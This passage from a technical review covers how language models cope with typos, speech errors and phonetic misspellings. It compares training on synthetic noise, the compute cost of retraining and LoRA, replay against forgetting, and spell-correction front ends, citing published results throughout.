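In *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested five kinds of unexpected input that voice assistants and booking systems receive. The task was again to pick out details from users' requests, here about hotels, trains and restaurants. Crowd workers produced the noisy requests. The table gives F1 scores for a BERT-based model trained without added noise, with random changes to letters, and with words replaced by others that sound the same.

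| Test requests | No added noise | Letter changes | Sound-alike words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Typos | 67.6 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| Speech errors | 82.8 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Paraphrased | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| Wordier | 84.4 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| Simplified | 87.7 | 86.9 | 87.5 |

Here tolerance did carry over between kinds of error, though only in part. Sound-alike words recovered about a sixth of what typos had cost, and letter changes recovered a similar share of the loss from speech errors. Neither helped when people had reworded the whole request. (Such rewording isn't text noise, but users do it all the time.)

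Liu and colleagues also tried noise meant to imitate rewording. With an older type of network, inserting random words lowered the score on wordier requests from 82.2 to 81.9, and deleting words raised the score on simplified ones from 85.9 to 87.5. They conclude that simple rules are a poor substitute for how people rephrase things.

Whether a model can learn from noisy examples also depends on how it divides text into units. In *MANTa*, Godey, Castagné and colleagues (2022) compared small versions of T5 and the byte-level ByT5 with their own MANTa-LM, which learns to group bytes into blocks. All three are pretrained to restore missing spans. They were tested on film reviews in which a program had deleted, replaced or inserted 5%, 10% or 15% of the bytes. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the three models did about equally well at each noise level. After fine-tuning on reviews with the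 same noise, ByT5 and MANTa-LM adapted, while T5's accuracy fell quickly as the noise increased.

In that experiment, reading bytes helped a model learn the noise it was trained on but did not make it more tolerant of noise it had never seen. The larger ByT5 that Xue and colleagues tested was more tolerant of unseen noise, so the benefit may depend on model size or the amount of pretraining.

A model that reads tokens may still lose accuracy on noisy text even after training on the same kind of noise. In *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling*, Lee, Guo and Qiu (2022) removed 10% of the letters from both the training and the test text of a sentence-pair task. BERT scored 73.8%, compared with 86.4% when both were clean, and the encoder of ByT5 scored 78.7%, compared with 84.2%. Putting everything in capitals still lowered BERT's score by 8.5 points, but ByT5's by only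 one. ByT5 was also pretrained on web text with plenty of noise in it, so reading bytes instead of tokens may not account for the whole difference.

### Larger models have less to gain

The translation studies of 2017 and 2019 started from small models that handled noise poorly. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compares models of that type with larger ones. The table shows how many COMET points each model would lose in English-to-French translation if every word had two letters swapped, estimated from tests at lower and higher rates. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality, and all four models scored about 88 or 89 on clean text.

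| Model | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| OPUS, trained on one language pair | 71.0 |
| NLLB, trained on 202 languages | 21.8 |
| Tower, based on Llama 2 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.5 |

NLLB and Tower were not trained specifically to tolerate noise (the details of GPT-3.5's training are not public). Size and the number of languages don't fully explain the difference, because M2M, a multilingual model about as large as the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, did nearly as badly as OPUS. Models like NLLB and Tower lose less accuracy on noisy text, so training them on noise has less to recover. Peters and Martins call it an open question whether synthetic noise prepares a model for natural errors.

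In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each on about 123,000 instructions with good responses. For the noisy versions, they misspelled, deleted, inserted, replaced or shuffled words in some or all of the instructions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored five to seven points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when the test instructions were noisy. Models trained with noise in all of the instructions scored only 0.1 to 1.4 points higher on the noisy test than those trained without it.

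The biggest gain came on hard reasoning tasks, where Qwen-2.5-7B scored 54.8% with noise in half of its training instructions and 50.6% with none. But the same model had scored 54.9% before any fine-tuning, so the noise only prevented a loss that clean fine-tuning caused. The mathematics results are hard to interpret because accuracy rises from about 13% to 45% as the share of damaged test instructions grows from 25% to 100%.

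The models were tested on the same six kinds of noise they were trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether tolerance carries over to other errors. A smaller result from Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, suggests that training can shift tolerance from one kind of error to another. They had Llama 3 and Flan-T5 repair damaged instructions before following them, first without special training and then after fine-tuning on 2,900 examples of mixed damage. With fine-tuning, the relative drop in performance caused by replaced words fell from 12.5% to 7.2%, but the drop caused by changed letters rose from 1.5% to 3.0%.

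Fine-tuning on text with a few typos seems to do little harm to performance on clean text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning three models on data in which up to 40% of the examples had typos in about 10% of their words, or at most roughly 4% of all words. At the highest noise level, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 94.1%, and its score for translating clean text barely changed, from 51.95 to 52.04. Its score for answering questions fell from 85.7 to 83.7, though it had risen slightly at lower noise levels. Belinkov and Bisk found a much larger loss, of a third, but their program had replaced about 40% of the words. All of these tests used clean text, so they can't show whether the models learned to tolerate typos.

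### Choosing the noise for a new model

The following procedure guards against most of the failures above.

1. Take the kinds and rates of error from the noise profile. Set aside some of the hand-corrected messages for testing, and don't use those to choose the training noise.
2. Mix several kinds. For typed text, include missing and added letters; for speech, include words that sound alike. Start with more than half of the words clean, and draw new noise on every pass. The program should leave digits alone, as it should in a test, so that the model doesn't learn to distrust correct numbers.
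3. Leave one kind of error out of the training mixture and use it as a test. If the score on that kind doesn't improve, the model has learned particular errors and will probably need new training when the errors change. The final version can include the missing kind.
4. Fine-tune a second model in the same way on clean text. Compare the two on clean text, on the trained kinds of noise, on the kind left out, and on the messages set aside.

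The French model that Belinkov and Bisk trained on scrambling and typos shows why the third step matters. It scored 39.13 on scrambling and 38.22 on typos, and lost only 3.3 points on clean text. But on natural errors, which it had not seen in training, it scored 18.71, barely above the 17.42 of the model trained on clean text.

A loss on clean text may still be worth accepting if enough of the input is noisy. Suppose a share s of messages contain errors. Noisy training then pays off when

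s · (gain on noisy messages) > (1 − s) · (loss on clean messages).

For German, Karpukhin and colleagues found a gain of 3.39 BLEU at an error rate of 9.7% and a loss of 0.67 on clean text, so the two sides are equal when s is about 17%. This is a rough guide because BLEU scores don't add up exactly across messages. It also treats all messages as equally important, which may not suit a team that handles medical or legal questions.

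## What it costs to retrain for a new kind of noise or a new domain

A model trained to tolerate one kind of noise may need more training when the noise changes, because tolerance carries over only partly between kinds of error. The noise might change when a company adds voice input to a service that people used to type into, or opens in a country where customers spell English by the sounds of another language. Retraining a model with eight billion parameters takes anywhere from a few GPU-hours to about half a million, depending on how much of the original training the team repeats.

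### Four ways to change a model

Pretraining from scratch is the most expensive option. It takes trillions of tokens of text, and the team must then repeat every later stage of training, but the team can change anything, including the tokenizer.

Continued pretraining updates all the weights of a trained model. It requires either unlabelled text from the new domain or clean text and a program that adds the new errors. It may weaken the model's ability to follow instructions, so the model usually needs some fine-tuning afterwards.

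Fine-tuning on noised task data also updates all the weights, but on far fewer examples. It needs labelled examples and a program to add the errors. The gain may be limited to that task.

The cheapest choice is to freeze the model and train small added modules. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the model has a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

W + (α/r) · BA

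instead. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank r is 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The training data can be the same as for fine-tuning or continued pretraining.

### Estimating the computing cost

A common rule of thumb is that training takes

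6 × parameters × tokens

operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again.

Lewis and colleagues trained the full-size BART for 500,000 steps, with 8,000 sequences in each. Its 24 layers and its vocabulary come to about 400 million parameters. If a sequence has 512 tokens, the length used for RoBERTa, whose training scale BART copied, the total is

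6 × (4 × 10⁸) × (500,000 × 8,000 × 512) ≈ 5 × 10²¹ operations.

BART accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so the true figure could be as much as twice that. An Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training. At 40% of that speed, training BART would take about 11,000 GPU-hours. On the newer H100, which is about three times as fast, it would take about 3,400.

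Published training times suggest that 40% of peak speed is optimistic for a small team. Kamal Eddine, Tixier and Vazirgiannis (*BARThez*, 2020) trained a French BART from scratch and also continued training mBART, a multilingual BART, on the same French text to produce mBARThez. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (*BioBART*, 2022) continued BART's pretraining on summaries of medical research papers. The last column below gives the rule-of-thumb estimate at 40% of peak speed, assuming four bytes per token for the French corpus and 512 tokens per medical text.

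| Model | Training | Hardware and time | GPU-hours reported | GPU-hours estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARThez | From scratch | 128 V100s, 60 hours | 7,680 | 1,800 |
| mBARThez | Continued | 128 V100s, 30 hours | 3,840 | 1,000 |
| BioBART, base | Continued | 16 A100s, 100 hours | 1,600 | 300 |
| BioBART, large | Continued | 16 A100s, 168 hours | 2,688 | 840 |

(The V100 is an older GPU, with a peak of about 125 trillion operations per second.)

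The real runs took roughly three to five times as long as the estimates. At the speed of the large BioBART, BART would have needed about 35,000 A100-hours. A team can train for an hour to measure the actual speed before it sets a budget.

Continued pretraining takes relatively little compute because it starts from a model that has already been trained. Pretraining mBART took 256 V100s more than two and a half weeks, or over 107,000 GPU-hours, and the further pretraining that produced mBARThez added less than 4% to that. mBARThez wrote better summaries than BARThez, which took twice as many GPU-hours as that further pretraining, but mBARThez is also nearly three times as large. The large BioBART processed at most about a thirteenth as many tokens in its continued pretraining as BART had in its original pretraining.

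The same arithmetic gives rough estimates for training a current model with eight billion parameters. The first row uses Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, and the second uses BioBART's 157 billion. The last two assume three passes over 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

| Route | Operations | H100-hours at 40% of peak | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining anew | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1.5 million |
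| Continued pretraining | 7.5 × 10²¹ | 5,200 | $16,000 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 | $15 |
| LoRA | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | $10 |

The price per hour is an assumption, and a team that trains as slowly as the ones above would pay three to five times as much. Even so, the large gap is between fine-tuning and continued pretraining, which costs about 1,000 times more.

LoRA saves only about a third of the computing, because the program must still run the whole model and pass the error signal back through it. Skipping the calculation of updates for the frozen weights lowers the 6 in the formula to about 4. The main saving is in memory. Updating every weight typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for this model, which is more than a single H100 can hold. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 GB and the added weights take very little.

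### Costs outside the computing bill

For the cheaper routes, people's time costs more than the GPUs. Ingólfsdóttir, Ragnarsson and colleagues (2023), in *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora*, fine-tuned models to correct Icelandic. Training a version of mBART on synthetic errors took a day on one A100. To make the errors, the researchers wrote a program that used a grammatical tagger and rules specific to Icelandic to produce 35 million sentence pairs. They then trained the models further on about 64,000 sentences that language experts had corrected, including some by children, people with dyslexia and second-language learners. At one minute per sentence, the corrections would have taken more than 1,000 hours.

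A team that only wants a noise profile needs fewer corrections and can manage with a few hundred messages, but it has to collect a new set each time the noise changes.

A faster training method doesn't reduce the testing either. Three hours of LoRA training can change a model's answers to any input, so the team has to repeat its tests on clean text, the new errors, the old errors, and the model's other tasks for users. If the team trains several candidates with different noise mixtures, it has to test each one.

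Small modules help most with redeployment. A fully fine-tuned copy of an eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB, while a LoRA module may take up a few tens of megabytes. A team can therefore keep one copy of the model in memory with one module for typed messages and another for transcripts. It can also add BA to W permanently, so the model runs as fast as before. But a module fits only the model it was trained with, so a team that moves to a newer model must train the module again. A team that uses a commercial model over the internet can't use any of the four routes unless the provider offers fine-tuning.

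### A new kind of noise: phonetic misspellings

Gupta and colleagues used continued pretraining to prepare models for phonetic misspellings, such as "eksam" for "exam". They had identified sound changes by converting English words into another script and back, and their program, Bi-Phone, uses the ten most common for each language. To misspell a word, it changes some of the sounds, with more common changes being more likely. It then chooses letters for each sound, favoring spellings that are more common in a pronouncing dictionary.

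If the intended word w has the sounds s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of the misspelling w′ is

P(w′ | w) = Σ Πᵢ P(s′ᵢ | sᵢ) · P(w′ᵢ | s′ᵢ),

where the sum covers every sequence of changed sounds s′ that could produce w′, and w′ᵢ is the letter or letters written for the i-th sound. This is a noising function for single words. It treats each sound separately, although in real speech the neighbouring sounds also matter.

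To test models on these errors, the researchers built FunGLUE from seven tasks in SuperGLUE, a standard set of tests of English understanding. They misspelled about 30% of the words in one part of each item, usually the question. One question became "is it pasebal for someone to die of lafter". They used only misspellings typical of Hindi and Bengali speakers, left the shortest words alone, and checked every misspelling by hand. But the 30% rate is well above the 5% to 22% that Náplava and colleagues measured in real writing.

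The researchers tested base-sized versions of mT5, which reads tokens, and ByT5, which reads bytes. They fine-tuned both on clean text only. They also made a second version of each model with 100,000 more steps of pretraining (10% more) before fine-tuning. Of this extra training, 80% was ordinary reconstruction of missing spans. In the other 20%, the model received a word and had to output its sounds, so "building" became "B, IH, L, D, IH, NG". Words that sound alike have the same output, so the researchers expected the model to represent them with similar vectors.

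They compared this with correcting the text, using either NeuSpell, a spell-checker built on BERT, or a large BERT that filled in a mask in place of each misspelled word. The researchers marked the misspelled words for both correctors, an advantage the correctors wouldn't have in practice. The table averages the scores on the seven tasks.

| Test text and method | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 73.3 | 74.7 |
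| Misspelled text | 65.6 | 69.1 |
| Misspelled, corrected by NeuSpell | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| Misspelled, corrected by BERT | 64.1 | 64.9 |
| Misspelled, after phonetic pretraining | 64.6 | 73.5 |

Phonetic pretraining recovered about four fifths of what ByT5 had lost. ByT5's accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 70.4% to 76.2%, and its F1 score on CB, a similar task, rose from 73.7 to 85.5. mT5 gained three points on a yes-or-no question task but lost more than six on RTE. Gupta and colleagues suggest that misspelled words break into tokens that were rare in mT5's training data, so its vectors for those tokens are poor.

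Correction made ByT5 worse on nearly every task. NeuSpell often replaced a misspelling with a word that was even further from the intended one. BERT tended to supply the right type of word, such as an adjective for an adjective, but not the right word. It also had little correct context to use, since almost a third of the surrounding words were misspelled too. NeuSpell helped mT5 slightly on average, but most of that improvement came from a nine-point gain on COPA, a test with only 100 questions. Both correctors date from 2020 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about newer ones.

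### How much of the gain came from the sounds

ByT5's largest gains were on the smallest tests. On CB, which has 56 items, four more correct answers raised F1 by almost 12 points. On COPA, the gain was eight answers out of 100. The RTE result is more reliable, with 16 more correct answers out of 277. On the four larger tests, the gains were between 0.3 and 2.7 points. ByT5 improved on all seven tasks, but most of the gains were smaller than the average gain.

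It's also unclear what caused the improvement. Gupta and colleagues did not train a version of ByT5 for the same 100,000 steps on span reconstruction alone, so the extra training may account for some of the gain. On two tasks, the phonetic ByT5 scored higher on misspelled text than the original had on clean text. Better knowledge of sounds can't explain that, because the original model faced no misspellings. Either the extra training improved the model in general or the difference is due to chance. The phonetic model's scores on clean text would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

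mT5 is a partial control, because it had the same extra steps and its average fell. More training evidently doesn't help every model. But ByT5 may simply have had more left to learn, since it had seen only about a quarter as much text.

The phonetic ByT5 probably saw some noisy data in training, although the researchers emphasise that it saw none. The word list for its sound task contained the two million most frequent words from the web, far more than any English dictionary. Many entries must have been names, foreign words and misspellings, and the program that supplied the pronunciations would have given a misspelling such as "pasebal" nearly the same sounds as "possible". The task may therefore have taught the model some misspellings directly, which would be an advantage for a team that wants to copy the method.

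For an eight-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, 10% more pretraining would take about 50,000 H100-hours. Nobody has shown how few steps would be enough. Changing the objective can take less. Ye and colleagues turned Qwen2.5 into the diffusion model Dream with about 3% more text, although Dream did not become measurably more tolerant of noise. A team could also fine-tune on Bi-Phone's misspellings for a few dollars. Gupta and colleagues ruled this out for their own test because training and testing on errors from the same program would have been unfair.

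### A new domain: medical text

A new domain brings new words and a new style, and often new errors. Yuan and colleagues built BioBART to handle the words and style of medical text by continuing BART's pretraining for 120,000 steps on 41 GB of medical abstracts. They then fine-tuned it on medical tasks and compared it with an ordinary BART fine-tuned in the same way.

The gains were modest for 2,688 GPU-hours of retraining. The large model's ROUGE-1 score for summarizing patients' questions rose from 53.7 to 55.6, and its accuracy in matching medical terms used on Reddit to a standard list rose from 80.7% to 81.8%. It did no better at finding side effects of drugs in social media posts. On HealthCareMagic, a collection of online conversations between patients and doctors, its summaries scored slightly lower than BART's.

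Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to the difference between scientific abstracts and clinical conversations. That is plausible, though the Reddit result shows that training on abstracts can help with informal text when the task depends on medical vocabulary. Abstracts are also carefully edited, so a model trained on them will learn few of the misspellings that patients make. None of the tests measured tolerance of errors separately.

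The researchers also had to decide whether to keep both parts of BART's noise, text infilling and sentence shuffling. Lewis and colleagues had combined the two even though shuffling clearly helped on only one of their tasks, and Kamal Eddine and colleagues did the same when training BARThez. Yuan and colleagues instead compared versions of the base model, training each for 40,000 steps.

| Pretraining on medical text | Question summaries (ROUGE-L) | Matching Reddit terms | Finding side effects (F1) |
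|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 78.3% | 68.4 |
| Infilling and shuffling | 49.3 | 79.3% | 68.0 |
| Infilling only | 51.7 | 79.4% | 69.2 |

Extra pretraining with shuffling produced worse summaries than no extra pretraining, so the researchers used only infilling for the final model. The differences are small and come from single runs, but infilling alone did better on nearly every measure. Each version was trained for a third as many steps as the final run, a reasonable amount of compute for finding out that a noising function does harm.

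### Forgetting, and replaying old data

A model can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the training objective covers only the new data. If those data are all misspelled medical questions, each update lowers the loss on them, but nothing prevents it from raising the loss on legal documents or clean text. *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk in speech models that learn in several stages, where it comes from the large differences in tasks and data between stages.

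The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old data into the new training. The loss becomes

λ · (loss on new data) + (1 − λ) · (loss on old data),

where λ is the share of new data. Replay adds to the cost. If λ is one half, the team processes twice as much text for the same amount of new material. It also needs the old data, which the developers of most downloadable models don't publish, so a team may have to substitute similar text. For noise training, clean text is the obvious thing to replay.

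In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues adapt chat models to new languages using unlabelled text. They need only a small sample of old data, which they use to score how much each parameter matters for the model's existing abilities. They then update only selected parameters to preserve those abilities.

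Speech recognition provides a direct measurement of forgetting. Some recent recognisers pass audio through a speech encoder and then a small network called a projector, which turns the result into vectors that a language model can take as input. To the language model, these vectors resemble badly garbled text, and it learns to produce a clean transcript from them. A team can therefore adapt the recogniser to a new field without any recordings. It takes transcripts from that field, replaces and repeats random characters, and trains the language model to restore the original, much as in denoising pretraining. (The first paper on this method, by Carofilis, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), *Text-Only Adaptation in LLM-Based ASR Through Text Denoising*, carries a notice that its test sets were incomplete and that a revised version replaces its results. The figures below come from later papers.)

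Training on the new transcripts alone damages the link between speech and text. Bañeras-Roux, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation*, prevented this with replay, which mixes old data into each training batch. When they adapted a recogniser to banking calls, batches with about half new text worked best. The other half was old data in three forms: recordings with their transcripts, the garbled text closest to the projector's output, and artificially corrupted transcripts.

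They then tested for forgetting on the old data, a mixture of banking, insurance and healthcare calls, on which the recogniser's word error rate had been 12.8% before adaptation. Training only on recordings of new banking calls improved results on those calls but raised the error rate on the old mixture, even though it included banking. The error rate rose less in the versions trained with replay. All the versions changed only LoRA modules, so freezing the original weights did not by itself prevent forgetting.

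Training on corrupted text alone gave an error rate of 6.38% on banking calls, compared with 4.55% for training on all the recordings. Combining the corrupted text with recordings for just a tenth of the banking data, less than four hours of speech, worked about as well as using all the recordings. With typed text, a few hand-corrected messages may similarly supplement a large amount of synthetic noise, but this experiment doesn't test that.

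### Adapting from documents alone

A new customer may have no transcripts, only manuals and web pages. In *No Audio, No Transcripts, No Problem*, Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text is enough. They used the same denoising method, with half new text and half old data. They trained only rank-16 LoRA modules on two of the matrices in each layer of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, about 4.6 million parameters, or 0.14% of the model.

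They tried two sources of new text. One was the documents' original sentences, and the other was phone calls that a language model invented from each document, with hesitations, repetitions and numbers spelled out as words. The table gives word error rates on real customer calls.

| Calls about | No adaptation | Real transcripts | Documents as written | Invented calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 10.90% | 9.13% | 10.93% | 9.41% |
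| Healthcare | 6.85% | 6.13% | 7.63% | 6.29% |
| Retail | 20.48% | 17.59% | 18.79% | 17.18% |

The invented calls worked almost as well as real transcripts, and slightly better for retail. The original documents did not help with banking and made healthcare results worse, although they contained the same names and technical terms. The invented calls may have done better partly because they supplied far more text. But on recorded lectures, where people speak more as they write, the written documents did about as well as the invented conversations. As with BioBART's abstracts, the right vocabulary was not always enough when the style differed from that of the target text.

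Generating more text is an inexpensive way to lower the error rate. For lectures on animation, the researchers first generated 141 conversations, the same as the number of real recordings, and the error rate was 16.13%. With 1,000 generated conversations, it fell to 15.68%, close to the 15.55% achieved with real transcripts.

A company's own documents may work less well than these did. No public collection pairs documents with recordings, so the researchers had a language model write the documents from topics, names and terms it had extracted from real training transcripts. They rejected any document that left out more than a tenth of those terms. A real manual may leave out more of the terms people say, and it may use a product's official name when customers use another.

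## Correcting the input and leaving the model unchanged

A team that has trained a model to tolerate typos must repeat the training when it moves to a newer model. A corrector avoids this because it changes only the text. Sperduti and Moreo note that many industrial systems already put a spelling corrector or text normaliser in front of a core designed for clean text. Correctors range from a few lines of rules to a second language model, and all of them can introduce errors into correct text.

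### How a corrector can add errors

Suppose a corrector fixes 80% of wrong words but also introduces errors into 1% of the right ones. The table shows the effect on 100 words.

| Wrong words before | Left unfixed | Newly spoiled | Wrong words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.995 | about 1.1 |

The same program removes more than half the errors from careless typing and doubles the errors in careful writing. In general, if a share e of the words is wrong, and the corrector fixes a share f of those and spoils a share s of the others, the share of wrong words afterwards is

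e(1 − f) + (1 − e)s.

Correction reduces the number of wrong words only if e is greater than s / (f + s), which here is 0.01/0.81, or 1.2%. If only 0.5 words in 100 are wrong, a corrector that fixes every error but spoils 1% of the correct words leaves about one wrong word in 100, twice as many as before. For fairly clean text, the spoiling rate therefore matters much more than the fixing rate. A team can estimate the spoiling rate by running the corrector on the hand-corrected version of its sample, where almost any change is a mistake.

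The formula counts all wrong words equally, but a correct word that the corrector spoils can do more harm than a typo. A model can still interpret "doctro" as "doctor". If a corrector changes the surname "Smyth" to "Smith", the model receives a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

### Normalising characters, spaces and capitals

The lightest method is a set of fixed rules that give equivalent characters a single form. For example, Japanese keyboards can produce wide Latin letters, which computers store as different characters from ordinary Latin letters. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, defines a conversion called NFKC that turns the wide letters into ordinary ones. The conversion takes negligible time, but it also turns "10²" into "102", so applying it blindly to mathematics can change the meaning.

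Stray spaces are just as easy to remove, and they can matter a great deal to a small model. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, tested prompts with irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:". On a multiple-choice test of common sense, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters fell from 62% to 34%, and Gemma 3 with one billion fell from 43% to zero. Even guessing would score more than zero, so Gemma was evidently failing to give its answer in the required form. The researchers dealt with this by restricting which tokens the model could output, but deleting the space would remove the cause. (The rule must leave program code alone, since spaces at the start of a line can change what the code does.)

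Capitals are riskier to change, because they help a model recognise names. It is safer to lowercase only messages typed entirely in capitals, where the capitals carry no information.

Normalisation can't correct typing errors, because it only replaces characters with equivalent ones. In Japanese, for example, typing "sanak" for "sanka" (participation) produces a meaningless string of characters that normalisation can't turn back into the word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* reports that swapped and mistaken keystrokes consistently lowered the accuracy of eleven models, while wide letters had little effect. The errors that normalisation fixes are therefore among the least harmful to these models.

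### Checking words against a dictionary

A dictionary spell-checker looks up each word. If the word is missing, it lists the dictionary words within one or two edits and picks the most common. For "doctro", one edit gives 6 deletions, 5 swaps, 156 replacements and 182 insertions, or 349 strings including duplicates. Two edits give about 130,000, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second.

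The simplest checkers ignore the rest of the sentence. "Exam", "essay" and "seam" are all two edits from "eksam", so the checker chooses whichever is most common in its word counts, even if the sentence is about a doctor. It also misses errors that are real words, such as "won", and may "correct" a name that isn't in its dictionary. Adding the names of products, places and customers to the dictionary reduces these false corrections.

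Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, used the spell checker pyspellchecker to correct text before it reached GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used GPT-4o to add errors to two sets of arithmetic problems and a set of common-sense questions. GPT-4o either scrambled or changed letters ("tmies" for "times") or replaced them with look-alikes ("tīmês").

| Test | Clean | Changed letters | After checking | Look-alikes | After checking |
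|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 95.7% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 91.9% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 90.5% | 87.0% | 92.1% | 85.3% | 91.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 56.9% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 72.3% |

Checking the text improved accuracy in five of the six results. The researchers emphasise the one where it lowered accuracy, which they attribute to the checker replacing important words with irrelevant ones. On MultiArith, accuracy was higher on the checked text than on the clean text, so differences of a point or two in this table may be due to chance.

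Dictionary-based correction works less well when words have many forms or when misspellings differ greatly from the intended word. In Belinkov and Bisk's test, Google's spell checker slightly lowered the quality of Czech translations. A checker that did use context made ByT5 perform worse on nearly every task with phonetic misspellings.

### A trained word recogniser

A learned corrector can use the whole sentence to infer the intended word. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes an influential early example. The corrector represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. "Doctor" and "dcotor" therefore have the same representation, but "doctro" has a different one because its last letter has changed. A small recurrent network processes these representations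 in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position.

The researchers trained the correction network much like a denoising model. They took 8,544 film reviews, damaged the words by swapping, dropping, adding or mistyping letters, and had the network restore the originals. Judging by the dimensions in the paper, the network has about 1.1 million parameters, roughly 1% of the size of the BERT model whose input it corrected, so it adds little delay.

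The network can output only the 10,000 words in its vocabulary. For anything else it predicts "unknown", and the researchers tried three ways to handle this:

- pass the word through as typed
- replace it with "a", a word that says nothing about whether a review is positive
- ask a second recogniser, trained on 54,000 other reviews with a vocabulary of 78,000 words

They tested these against an attacker who tries every possible one-letter change inside the longer words until BERT misjudges the review. A stronger attacker may change two letters. The word error rate in the table comes from a separate test in which a program put random errors in nearly every longer word.

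| Protection | Word error rate | Accuracy, no attack | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline, a spell-checker that uses context | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words sent to second recogniser | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
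| Recogniser, unknown words replaced with "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The most accurate recogniser did not give the most protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by measuring sensitivity. They run every misspelling an attacker could make of one word in a sentence through the recogniser and count how many different inputs reach the classifier. Sensitivity is that count divided by the number of misspellings, averaged over sentences. It was 30% when unknown words passed through unchanged, 15% when the second recogniser handled them and 11% when they were replaced with "a". Each distinct input gives the attacker another chance to find one that BERT gets wrong, so a recogniser that makes more mistakes can still be safer if its mistakes are all the same.

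This matters most for spam filters and content moderation, where people misspell words on purpose. Ordinary users don't search for the typo that will do the most damage, so for them the word error rate is probably the better guide. The advantage of "a" was only two points for one-letter attacks and half a point for two-letter ones.

Replacing unknown words can erase correctly spelled names. When the researchers tested the version that substitutes "a" for unknown words on a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy on clean text fell from 89% to 84% for this reason. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not lower accuracy on clean text and still protected BERT well. Losing names would do even more harm in a chatbot, since the unknown word may be what the question is about.

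### One code for many spellings

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) took the idea of low sensitivity further in *Robust Encodings*. Their method gives the same code to words that are easily mistaken for each other, so a typo rarely changes the code. It doesn't try to find the intended word.

For example, "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing. If "at" and "aunt" share a code, the program doesn't have to choose between them. The simplest version links every pair of words that could produce the same typo, then gives each connected group one code. This merges too many words, such as "at" and "about", which can't produce the same typo but are linked through other words.

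The better version weighs two aims. Stability rewards groupings in which the typos of a word lead to few different codes:

stability = −Σ (frequency of w) × (number of codes that w and its typos can produce),

where the sum runs over the 100,000 most frequent words. Fidelity rewards giving common words separate codes, so that the model can still tell them apart. Starting with every word in its own group, the program keeps merging the pair of groups that most improves a weighted sum of the two, and stops when no merger helps. A typo gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. The code itself is simply the most common word in the group.

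This method changes the model, because the model has to be trained on these codes. Without that training, it would misinterpret a sentence in which "at" may stand for a rarer word. Jones and colleagues used the same codes for all six of their tasks but fine-tuned BERT separately on each one.

In return, it can guarantee that BERT classifies a particular sentence correctly whichever of the allowed typos an attacker chooses. The attacker may put one typo inside every word, which gives "the movie was miserable" more than 430 million possible versions. For about two thirds of the film reviews, every version produced the same sequence of codes, and most other sentences produced only a few sequences. The researchers could check all of these and count a sentence as correct only if BERT was right every time. They could test the other methods against only a small selection of attacks, which makes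 those methods look more robust than they are.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT fine-tuned with added typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| Word recogniser, unknown words replaced with "a" | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Shared codes | 76.1% | 71.3%, guaranteed |

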